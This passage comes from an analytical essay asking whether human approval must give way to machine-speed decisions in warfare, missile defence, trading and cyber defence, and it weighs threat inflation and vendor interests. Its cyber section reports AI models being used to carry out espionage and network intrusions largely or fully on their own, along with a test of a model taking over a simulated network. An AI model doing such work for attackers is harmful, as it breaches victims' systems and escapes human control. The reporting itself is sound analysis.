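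Other Chinese writing expresses doubts about military AI. CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) notes that many Chinese experts worry about "untrustworthy" AI, and that the PLA's centralised decision-making might hinder AI decision support. Sam Bresnick's 2024 review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found defence experts concerned about poor data, vulnerable networks and unreliable systems. The Communist Party also has a political reason for caution, because the PLA is its army and a weapon that acts without orders is awkward for a party that insists on control. Even so, leaders who distrust their officers might prefer autonomous weapons.

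As for weapons in service, Jacob Stokes of CNAS said in 2024 that none of China's lethal force "appears to have meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". That judgement is more than two years old, and China has been buying military AI quickly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a CSET study of 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points to a Chinese dataset for training software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Both are good evidence that China wants AI for targeting, but neither shows who approves the decision to fire.

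The official positions of China and Russia don't settle whether they will act at machine speed. At the United Nations in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once started and that expand their own capabilities by learning. Few weapons in development would meet that definition. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient. It voted against a 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, noted that neither country had signed an American-initiated pledge to use military AI responsibly. President Putin has called for putting Russian-made AI into automated command systems, and a draft Russian law on AI from March 2026 exempts defence and security. These positions show that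 both governments, like the United States, want to keep their options open.

### Threat inflation and the two gaps

*Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Even an honest analyst will inflate a threat by filling every gap in the evidence with the most alarming possibility. Three questions help detect it. Has anyone observed the capability, or only inferred it? Is the speaker presenting the worst case as the likely one? Does the proposed remedy match what the speaker sells, or what the speaker's organisation wants to buy?

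The United States twice overestimated the Soviet Union in the 1950s. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew ten new Bison bombers past the stands, then brought them round again with eight more, so observers counted 28 aircraft when there were 18. At a time when the US Air Force wanted more bombers of its own, American projections of the Soviet long-range bomber force in 1960 ran as high as 800. The actual number was below 200. Observers had inferred a production line from the aircraft they saw, and the high projections depended on Soviet factories building bombers about as fast as they could.

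Fears of a missile gap followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American estimates soon allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The national intelligence estimate of June 1961 put the number of operational launchers at 50 to 100. Air Force intelligence estimated about 120, while the Army and Navy intelligence chiefs doubted there were more than a few. By September, with better satellite photographs, the official estimate had fallen to 10 to 25. The true figure was about four, and the United States already had dozens.

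In both cases the weapon was real, but the estimates of how many there were and how soon they would arrive were wrong. That mistake could be repeated with the V2U and the AI Molniya, since a handful of wrecks can show that a weapon exists but not how many a country has or what it will do with them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also helped inflate the threat by boasting about his missiles, and an analyst who takes Kronshtadt's exhibition materials at face value would be making a mistake similar to believing those boasts.

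Spy planes and satellites corrected the estimates. They would do little to show whether a drone needs human approval to fire, because that can depend on orders alone, as with the Altius drone. Analysts can tell from wreckage only when the hardware rules out an operator, as it does in the later V2Us. For a Chinese drone with a working data link, they would need evidence from exercises, intercepted orders or captured software to know whether anyone has to press a button before it fires.

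The claim that Russia has used drones without human approval is well supported, because people have examined the hardware. Coffman's claim about the aims of four countries is an inference, and the evidence for it varies greatly from country to country. Paul Scharre, who told Rodriguez that militaries have an incentive to keep getting faster, expects the shift to a battlefield singularity to take decades. One can share his worry about the incentive without believing that the shift has already happened.

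### Who gains from the warning, and from doubting it

Amir Husain and John Allen wrote "On Hyperwar" while Husain was running SparkCognition, an AI company he had founded. They were still making the article's argument in a 2021 talk to an American military audience. According to NSI's summary (2021), they said that adversaries were already investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and that the United States had to become an early adopter or decide more slowly than its opponents. Husain added that decision-makers needed to explore "deeper applications of AI", a recommendation that closely matched what his company sold.

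The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, had more influence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work was vice chair. The other members included academics, former officials and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business, all of which had cloud services or software to sell to the government. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that defending without AI against adversaries that operate at machine speed would invite disaster. It asked for much higher federal spending on AI and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but it also wanted Washington to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Schmidt went into the drone business after the commission had finished, so that business can't explain the 2021 report, but it is relevant to his warnings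 now. According to Steckler, Schmidt's companies make interceptors, attack drones and quadcopters that have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine.

Steckler reports that venture capitalists put nearly $50 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier. American defence appropriations reached about $1 trillion in 2026, and President Trump has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027. Only part of this money pays for AI, and very little of it depends on removing human approval. A company can sell a targeting system whether or not an officer has to confirm each target. Commercial interest is therefore a better reason to distrust the claim that rivals are racing ahead in AI than the claim that approval must go. Makers of drone swarms do have a commercial interest in removing approval, since a customer who needs one operator per drone will buy fewer drones.

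An interested speaker may still be right. During the missile gap debate, the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to prefer a low estimate, and theirs was closest to the truth. The drone at the petrol station also fits Frank Kendall's warning that some adversaries would take less care with civilians. People who sell a technology also know its limits, and some admit them. In January 2026, the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that makes AI guidance modules for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated".

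Institutions can play threats down as well as up. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre dismissed calls for more drones, saying the Army already had thousands and more would "start taking away from manned platforms". He was defending helicopters, and he was badly wrong about how warfare would develop. According to Steckler, Ukrainian leaders also resisted small piloted drones at first, and Russia gained an early advantage. Hundreds of Americans died in Iraq because mine-resistant vehicles arrived years late. Anyone who discounts every warning from an interested party would have made the same mistakes.

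Critics of autonomous weapons have interests of their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group, and campaigners against "killer robots" need the public to fear the weapons, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what the machines can do. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) states a professional interest in protecting AI research in its title. Anthropic's two restrictions may reflect sincere concern about reliability, but they also support its reputation for safety, which helps it recruit and sell to other customers. Anthropic has also profited from military work. Lawfare notes that American forces reportedly used Claude to begin operations in Iran less than 24 hours after the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk.

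Gupta and Reddie describe a subtler interest. American policy has often measured the danger of an AI system by the computing power used to train it. In their view, this gives the few companies that own such computing power great influence over what counts as a security risk, while governments overlook small systems already in combat. They note that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest Nvidia computers. The Russian drones that select their own targets run on the same kind of hardware. On this evidence, having the most advanced AI does not make a company an authority on how far autonomous weapons have spread, whether it is warning people or reassuring them.

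### Whether approval is what slows the American military

If American forces are behind, human oversight is only one possible reason. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants them to adopt AI faster, so he has no obvious motive to defend slow procedures. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Oversight comes last because it applies only after a system is in service, so its position doesn't mean it matters least. But letting a drone fire without human approval doesn't help if the Army hasn't built it, tested it or learned to use it.

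The Pentagon's Replicator programme, for example, set out in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a key reason. The programme had no budget line of its own, a committee of the military branches chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the purchase of the aircraft and the munition for its main drone. That drone cost about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. American manufacturers also struggle to do without Chinese parts. Letting the drones fire without approval would solve none of these problems. When the Navy was fighting the Houthis in 2024, one warship captain did delay an AI-based software update, but because of uncertainty about using it in combat, which reflects a lack of trust in the software.

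Others who want faster adoption have reached similar conclusions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds that the 2026 strategy targets slow accreditation, testing, contracting, hiring and access to data. War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon has since removed many of the paperwork barriers, and that policy, workforce and infrastructure are now the harder problems. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* argues that visions of drone swarms distract from the more immediate job of organising the service to use AI at all.

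The recent record also shows that a force can become much faster while people still approve strikes. An official quoted by Steckler said that computer vision raised the output of Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The figures don't measure the quality of the review, and people may not be able to examine 5,000 targets a day properly. Steckler also judges that the faster targeting did not bring strategic success in Iran.

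Waiting times for permission to fire have varied widely too. Pilots told Steckler they waited five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A person gave the clearance in both wars, but the rules were stricter in Afghanistan. A commander who finds an hour too long could therefore cut most of the wait by loosening the rules, without handing the decision to a machine. But strict rules exist largely to protect civilians, so loosening them would put more civilians at risk.

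Steckler expects oversight to be the tightest bottleneck for armed autonomous systems in use, and thinks a war much larger and faster than any so far could change how much authority commanders keep. He would accept total autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile on its way to a city.

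## Contests that reaction time decides: missile defence and fast trading

The premise that the side that decides faster wins is most convincing where someone can calculate the loss a delay causes. Two good examples are a warship under missile attack, where a decision can come too late to matter, and share trading, where firms spend heavily to beat each other by a few millionths of a second.

### A ship's ninety seconds

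A missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a formula for the distance at which a radar can first see it:

distance in km = 4.124 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres.

A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 92 seconds later. At one nautical mile, it is about six seconds away. In 2024, a Houthi missile got roughly that close to the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's automated Phalanx gun stopped it, as Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*.

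Some of the 92 seconds will pass before anyone has a decision to make. A rotating radar can detect the missile only once per turn. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001) report in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* that many surveillance systems wait for four sightings in seven turns before they report a track, meaning an object with a known path. If the radar turns once every five seconds, the fourth sighting comes at least 15 seconds after the first. Someone then has to judge what the object is and whether to fire. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) allow about 15 seconds for a manual decision in *Integrated Ship Defense*, an account of the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System by engineers at the laboratory behind it.

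The first interceptor therefore leaves 30 seconds after the first sighting, when the missile is almost 19 km away. Smith lists the short-range Evolved Sea Sparrow at Mach 3.5, or about 1,200 metres per second. At that speed it meets the missile 12 seconds later, about 15 km from the ship. If it misses, suppose the ship needs ten seconds to fire again, which is Smith's assumption. The ship can keep firing until the missile is within 1.5 km, the interceptor's minimum range, and after that it has only the gun. The number of shots depends on what the person has to approve:

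| What a person approves | Distance from the ship at each interception | Shots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18.5, 12.4, 7.5 and 3.6 km | 4 |
| The first shot only | 14.9, 9.5, 5.2 and 1.8 km | 4 |
| Every shot | 14.9 and 5.9 km | 2 |

Requiring approval for only the first shot brings each interception closer to the ship without reducing the number of shots, whereas requiring it for every shot halves that number. These calculations favour the ship because they ignore the time an interceptor needs to accelerate and the false echoes the sea produces. Still, 15 km is a plausible distance for a first interception. US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles (13 km) or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

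Lost shots matter more when several missiles come at once. Prengaman and colleagues calculate a ship's chance of stopping a whole raid from the chance *p* that one shot succeeds, the number of shots *M* at each missile, and the number of missiles *N*. The chance of stopping one missile is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*, so the chance of stopping all of them is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*)^*N*. Suppose four missiles are coming, each shot has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, and the ship can deal with all four at the same time. The chance that at least one missile gets through is under 1 percent with four shots at each, and 15 percent with two.

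The premise about speed is correct for defence against a faster missile, which leaves no time for even one approval. In an example from Prengaman and colleagues, the missile crosses a horizon 10 nautical miles away at almost three times the speed of sound and hits 20 seconds later. If tracking takes five seconds and the decision takes 15, the officer finishes deciding as the missile arrives. An interceptor launched automatically after five seconds would meet it about 8 km from the ship. The US Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) likewise gives a ship less than 30 seconds between the first chance to detect such a missile and impact.

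Defenders can also gain time without removing approval. Thomas and colleagues explain that the designers of the ship's system also used radar measurements of an object's speed, which let it accept a threatening track after one to three sightings instead of four. With a radar that turns once every five seconds, this saves 5 to 15 seconds, at most as much as removing the officer would save. Mounting the radar higher can save far more. By Smith's formula, an aircraft circling over the ship at 3,000 metres could detect the missile from about 235 km away, or 13 minutes before impact, if its radar could distinguish the missile from the waves.

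The designers also limited how often the system could fire at nothing. Thomas and colleagues required false engagements to be "many, many years" apart. Prengaman and colleagues report standards that are a hundred times stricter for an ordinary automatic missile launch than for a recommendation that an officer would review. But the standard for quick-reaction launches is no stricter than for recommendations, so the designers accepted more mistakes when the ship had the least time.

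### The race to an out-of-date price

Suppose a share trades at about £10 in London and on a second exchange. A market maker, a firm that profits by constantly offering to buy and sell, is offering to sell in London at £10.01. The price on the other exchange jumps to £10.05, and every fast firm sees this at almost the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while five other firms send orders to buy at £10.01. The London exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, that buyer gains 4 pence a share at the market maker's expense, which is called *latency arbitrage*, and the other four get nothing.

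If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker will lose this race five times out of six. It covers the losses by charging slightly more when it sells and paying slightly less when it buys the rest of the time, so other investors pay for those losses.

Fast traders can profit from public information by acting on it first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges create this race by handling orders one at a time, which rewards whoever is first. Using data accurate to the millisecond, they found that prices that normally move together stop doing so over very short intervals, and traders race to profit from each gap. They estimated that one pair of investments, futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year to the winners. Faster equipment did not eliminate these profits,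 which *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the same research, describes as looking like a "constant".

Speed races between trading firms were hard to measure across a whole market because ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so they show who won but not that anyone else was racing. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this with the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which Britain's financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. The records contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. Aquilina and colleagues looked for moments when several firms went for the same quote and some failed.

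The study found about one race per minute in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares. The top six firms had 82 percent of the wins and 87 percent of the losses.

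An average race was worth only about £2, but the total came to roughly £60 million a year in the UK. The researchers estimated that the races cost other trades 0.53 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent), out of an average trading cost of just over 3 basis points. Ending the races would therefore make trading about 17 percent cheaper. Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* gives the same percentage for the version published in 2022. In both versions, the researchers also estimated a total of $5 billion a year for the world's share markets, but that figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of trading in London.

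Newer studies have not replaced these figures. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) uses published quotes to count opportunities for latency arbitrage, but quotes don't record how many firms tried to take each one. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where orders also arrive within microseconds of each other. It treats races as the leading explanation but cannot confirm them, again because the public data leave out failed attempts. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the London study for the size of the problem.

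### Why firms join the race and most investors don't

Suppose two firms share a prize of £10 million a year, and a faster link costs £3 million. If neither buys the link, each makes £5 million. If only one buys it, it takes the whole prize and makes £7 million after costs, while the other makes nothing. If both buy it, they share the prize again and make £2 million each. Buying is the better choice whatever the other firm does, but when both buy, each ends up £3 million worse off than if neither had. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the real race as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which investors pay as well.

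Fast trading strongly supports the argument for matching a rival's speed. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would never win a race that lasts ten millionths of a second, so it has to automate or stop competing for those trades.

Most investors have never competed in these races. On the London estimate, someone who buys £10,000 of shares for retirement loses about 50 pence to them. How the companies perform over the next 20 years matters far more, and a faster connection wouldn't help with that. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households need not worry about latency arbitrage when they save, though the cost is significant for large investors. Slow investors have also gained from automation, because algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Being slow is therefore ruinous for a firm that lives by racing but costs a saver in the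 same market almost nothing. An army that hears that speed wins should ask whether its position in a given task is closer to the firm's or the saver's.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a rule that would remove most of the reward for being first. Under *frequent batch auctions*, the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the five buyers would have to outbid each other, and most of the 4 pence would go back to the market maker. A firm that was 5 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if the news came in the last 5 millionths of a second of the interval, about one time in 20,000. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching should make markets less vulnerable to small versions of the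 2010 flash crash. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) objects that remedies based on delay make everybody wait. The firms that profit from the race also have good reason to oppose the change.

### What makes speed decisive

In both contests, acting too late achieves nothing. An interceptor that leaves too late can't save the ship, and the second firm to reach a quote gets a failure message. But the ship only has to meet a deadline, so once it has time for every useful shot, it gains little by deciding faster. A trading firm never reaches that point, because a rival may always save another microsecond. Share trading is therefore a better example than missile defence of the pressure to match a rival's automation, even though far less is at stake.

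The side that needs more time also can't get it during the contest. A captain cannot slow the missile down, and a market maker cannot make its competitors wait. An aircraft with a radar would give the captain more time, and a batch auction would give the market maker more, but someone has to arrange these beforehand.

Speed is much less useful when the situation is hard to read. It takes no judgement to see that £10.05 is more than £10.01. A low object heading straight for a warship at 500 knots is almost as easy to recognise as a threat, though this may be possible only at the last moment. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, describes an imaginary night attack in which a hostile aircraft hides among commercial flights. The ships' system treats the aircraft as friendly until it breaks away, and confirms it as hostile only when it releases its missiles. A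 fast automatic response is valuable against those missiles, but if used against the aircraft a few minutes earlier, it could have killed a planeload of passengers.

Finally, waiting does irreversible damage, though this is truer of the ship than of the traders. The ship may not survive its first failure. A firm that loses a race has usually lost a couple of pounds, and another race in the same share will start in about a minute.

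A swarm of drones already diving at an air base probably has all of these features. Working through Lavender's list of targets has no such deadline. Judging whether a fleet is about to attack may have to be done quickly, but without clear evidence.

A hard deadline doesn't always require a fast decision. An eBay auction closes at a set time, so a bid in the last second leaves rivals no time to respond. But a bidder can choose a maximum days earlier and let the site bid up to it automatically. The officers in Whitely's story do much the same when they enter their firing rules earlier in the evening. This works if they can describe in advance what the machine should shoot at, which is easier for a missile than for a hostile aircraft among airliners.

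The hospital waiting for its engineer to approve a patch is harder to classify, because it may be able to disconnect the vulnerable machine until the engineer wakes up.

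## Machine-speed attacks on computer networks

Security companies argue that organisations like the hospital no longer have time to wake an engineer. Their evidence includes *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer they enter to others in the network. CrowdStrike (2026), an American firm that sells software to detect and stop intruders, put the average for criminals in 2025 at 29 minutes. Its head of counter adversary operations said that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win".

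The essayist in The Cipher Brief thinks human approval is easier to give up in computer security than in war, because a security failure compromises a network rather than destroying a building. The essayist calls the case for faster security decisions "arithmetic". That case depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw and how fast they spread once inside the network.

### What the 29 minutes means

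CrowdStrike says the 2025 average was 65 percent faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest intruder it saw took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

Defenders can't work out from an average breakout time how many attacks they would stop. Suppose a company needs 20 minutes to cut an infected computer off from the network. If every intruder takes 29 minutes to spread, the company stops all of them. If half take 5 minutes and half take 53, the average is still 29 minutes, but the company stops only half. CrowdStrike's announcement gives neither the range of times nor the number of intrusions. The average also presumably leaves out intruders who never got past the first computer, since they have no breakout time. If so, it measures only the speed of intruders who spread, and defenders could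 be stopping many others.

The 27-second record shows that such an attack is possible, which matters for worst-case planning because nobody could read an alert, judge it and respond in that time. But it doesn't show how common such attacks are, and the record will tend to fall as CrowdStrike observes more intrusions, even if attackers get no faster.

CrowdStrike also reported that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89 percent. That increase could be the same whether those attackers account for 2 percent of all intrusions or 50 percent, so it doesn't establish that AI is why breakout times fell.

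### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The Zero Day Clock publicly tracks the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig, created it. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* reports that Epp drew on 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, and that the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021. According to The Cipher Brief, the mean dropped below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the Clock projects one minute by 2028.

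These figures cover only disclosed flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*. Flaws that nobody attacks don't affect the average, so a mean of one day doesn't imply that a newly disclosed flaw will probably be attacked within a day.

Recent years also look faster than they will turn out to be, because the Clock can't include attacks that haven't happened yet. This bias could explain why the 2026 figure had fallen to minus 23 hours, meaning that the typical attack came before disclosure, although StackHawk (2026), another security vendor, concedes the bias and argues that it cannot. Suppose two flaws were disclosed this spring, and attackers used one two days before its disclosure but won't use the other until 2029. The average today is minus two days, but the final average will be more than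 a year.

Some of the dates are probably wrong as well. Jericho (2026) objects in *Zero Day Clock* that the public catalogue behind the Clock does not record when a flaw first became known. If a company announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the catalogue lists it on Friday, the attack appears to have come two days before disclosure. Jericho works on a competing database, which lists 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, compared with the Clock's 320. He also notes that few people were tracking exploitation in 2018, which makes the early figures a poor baseline.

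The trend is probably real, because other counts show it too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports VulnCheck data on 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had used almost 30 percent of them by the day the catalogue listed them, up from 24 percent, though a VulnCheck researcher gave the same warning about dates as Jericho. StackHawk cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12 percent of disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month, presumably counting only flaws exploited at some point. These shares are more useful than an average, because a company that takes a week to install patches can see that it would be too late for about 29 percent of those flaws.

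Attacks that come before a flaw is disclosed are alarming, but they are weak evidence against human approval. If the software's maker has not yet written a patch, the hospital's engineer cannot be delaying it. Removing approval helps only if a fix exists and the attack arrives while an engineer would still be reviewing it, as in the hospital example, where the tool wrote its own patch.

### Intrusions run by AI

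None of these figures shows how much of the work in an attack is done by AI. The best-known early evidence is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work independently, according to the summary in Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

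That percentage measures the division of labour, not speed. If an AI does nine-tenths of a job in an hour and then waits until morning for its operator, the job still takes all night. Anthropic could see this campaign only because the attackers were using its model. Its later study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 likewise could not include attackers it failed to catch or those who used other companies' models.

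In February 2026, NCC Group's chief scientist, commenting on the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), still saw "little evidence" of AI carrying out attacks in the many incidents the firm handles. That changed in September, when Google described criminals who used several AI agents to run a mass attack in six hours. Google's chief analyst, quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, expected criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

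In November, Google reported finding an operation against French websites in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google also counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew of them, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. August may have been unusual, but the monthly average for earlier in 2026 had already risen to 11. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most didn't work.

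Government agencies reported similar cases that month. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Italy's response team watched AI agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes the first five confirmed Swiss cases. Four of the attacks succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, without major disruption.

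The Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation whose ordinary defences blocked an AI agent might never have noticed it, so four out of five should not be read as an 80 percent success rate. Even so, some attackers now act without human approval, as the argument assumes rivals do, but this does not settle whether defenders must do the same.

### Hutchins's rebuttal and two old worms

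Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, disputes that defenders need AI to keep up. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on MalwareTech on 3 September 2026, he argues that attacks have been automated for decades and that the most effective defences are in place before an attack starts. The main step attackers still carry out by hand is spreading through a victim's network. Hutchins thinks they could automate much of that with an ordinary script, but haven't bothered because they already succeed so often.

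He also argues that a faster analyst, human or AI, may make no difference. After someone recognises an attack, other departments often have to agree on a response and carry it out, which can take days. If these steps take 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29, the defender loses even if an AI recognises the attack in a millisecond.

Two worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, are a good test of his view. Slammer, which struck in January 2003, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. At that rate, one infected machine becomes more than 100 in a minute and more than 17,000 in two. No committee could have approved a response in time, and even an automatic alarm would have been too late for the first victims.

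Slammer's traffic clogged the networks it was using, which slowed it down, and network operators then blocked that traffic. Restarting an infected server removed the worm, and a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier kept it from returning. Anyone who had already installed the patch was safe, even if an engineer had spent several weeks reviewing it first.

WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread in May 2017, about two months after Microsoft had released a patch. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found that the program tried to connect to an unregistered web address. He registered the address within hours, which accidentally triggered a kill switch. He estimates that WannaCry reached 3 to 16 million computers but locked the files on only a couple of hundred thousand. The worm kept spreading and still circulates. So a person stopped the damage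 from a machine-speed attack, but only because its makers had left a kill switch in it, which defenders can't count on.

Both cases support Hutchins's claim that machine-speed attacks are old and that preparing for them works better than reacting to them. They also support his opponents' argument, because many organisations had left a working patch uninstalled for months, surely in part because approval was slow. Most of WannaCry's victims would have been protected if they had let Windows install its updates automatically, although the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in July 2024 shows why some organisations prefer to check updates first.

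### Ottenheimer's objections

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, accepts Hutchins's remedies but not his use of evidence. In flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, he points out that Hutchins calls CrowdStrike's breakout times "solid numbers" but rejects the 89 percent figure, which comes from the same company's data and the same press release. This objection is fair about the sample, since both figures depend on which intrusions CrowdStrike happened to see. But timing an intruder's movements is easier than deciding who counts as an "AI-enabled" attacker, so Hutchins had some reason to trust the breakout times more.

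A stronger objection, from Hutchins, is that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI can't have started the trend. Ottenheimer replies that anyone could use the GPT-3 model without a waiting list from November 2021. CrowdStrike's graph can't settle the question, because it begins in 2021 and leaves hardly any period before AI to compare with. Hutchins may still be right, because criminals who could use GPT-3 did not necessarily do so, and it was a far weaker tool than today's models.

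Ottenheimer also objects that Hutchins bases his claim that AI-run attacks are "extremely rare" on his own experience as an analyst, which nobody else can check. Hutchins left out Anthropic's espionage case, which Ottenheimer distrusts because no one has corroborated it. Hutchins also left out the case of an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI tools to break into at least fourteen companies. Other researchers published full session logs of that case in June.

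Hutchins had also cited a test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model took over a simulated network in only 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Hutchins put the cost of each success at $8,000 to $42,000 and argued that criminals could hire people for less. Ottenheimer answers that criminals couldn't buy that model at any price, and that cheap models available to them have reproduced some of its best-known findings. The test is also a poor basis for predictions, because the model's results were still improving as the testers let it do more work.

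Hutchins may have been roughly right about how many attackers were using AI when he wrote. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the "marked rise" reported by the NCSC had made Hutchins's claim out of date. His advice held up better, because the NCSC said that the AI agents were exploiting old weaknesses and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

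### When flaws appear faster than fixes

Slammer and WannaCry used flaws that Microsoft had fixed months before, but defenders may no longer have that long to install patches. In an endorsement on the Zero Day Clock's site, the security researcher Clint Gibler writes that AI "finds and exploits vulnerabilities faster than we patch them". According to The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. An engineer who can review five patches a week will fall behind if fifty arrive.

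This is the best reply to Hutchins's history, but the problem it describes may be temporary. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares the new tools to the automated hacking software of the 2000s, which serious defenders adopted to test their own systems. It predicts that AI will leave some organisations exposed until defenders use it to find the same flaws. Hutchins answers that an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to move through the network. A network can keep stored passwords out of reach, give each computer a different administrator password and block connections between machines that don't need to communicate. These barriers work the same way whether the intruder takes 27 seconds or a week to move.

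### Barriers, automatic quarantine or an AI in charge

The speed of attackers is a reason to prepare barriers like these in advance. In *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026), IBM's Steve Wallin draws this conclusion from the speed of AI-assisted attacks, and adds that organisations should plan for recovery. Because this work is done before an attack, people can take weeks to approve it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists strengthening systems among the uses of AI, and an AI that finds weak points for an engineer to fix doesn't need authority to act alone.

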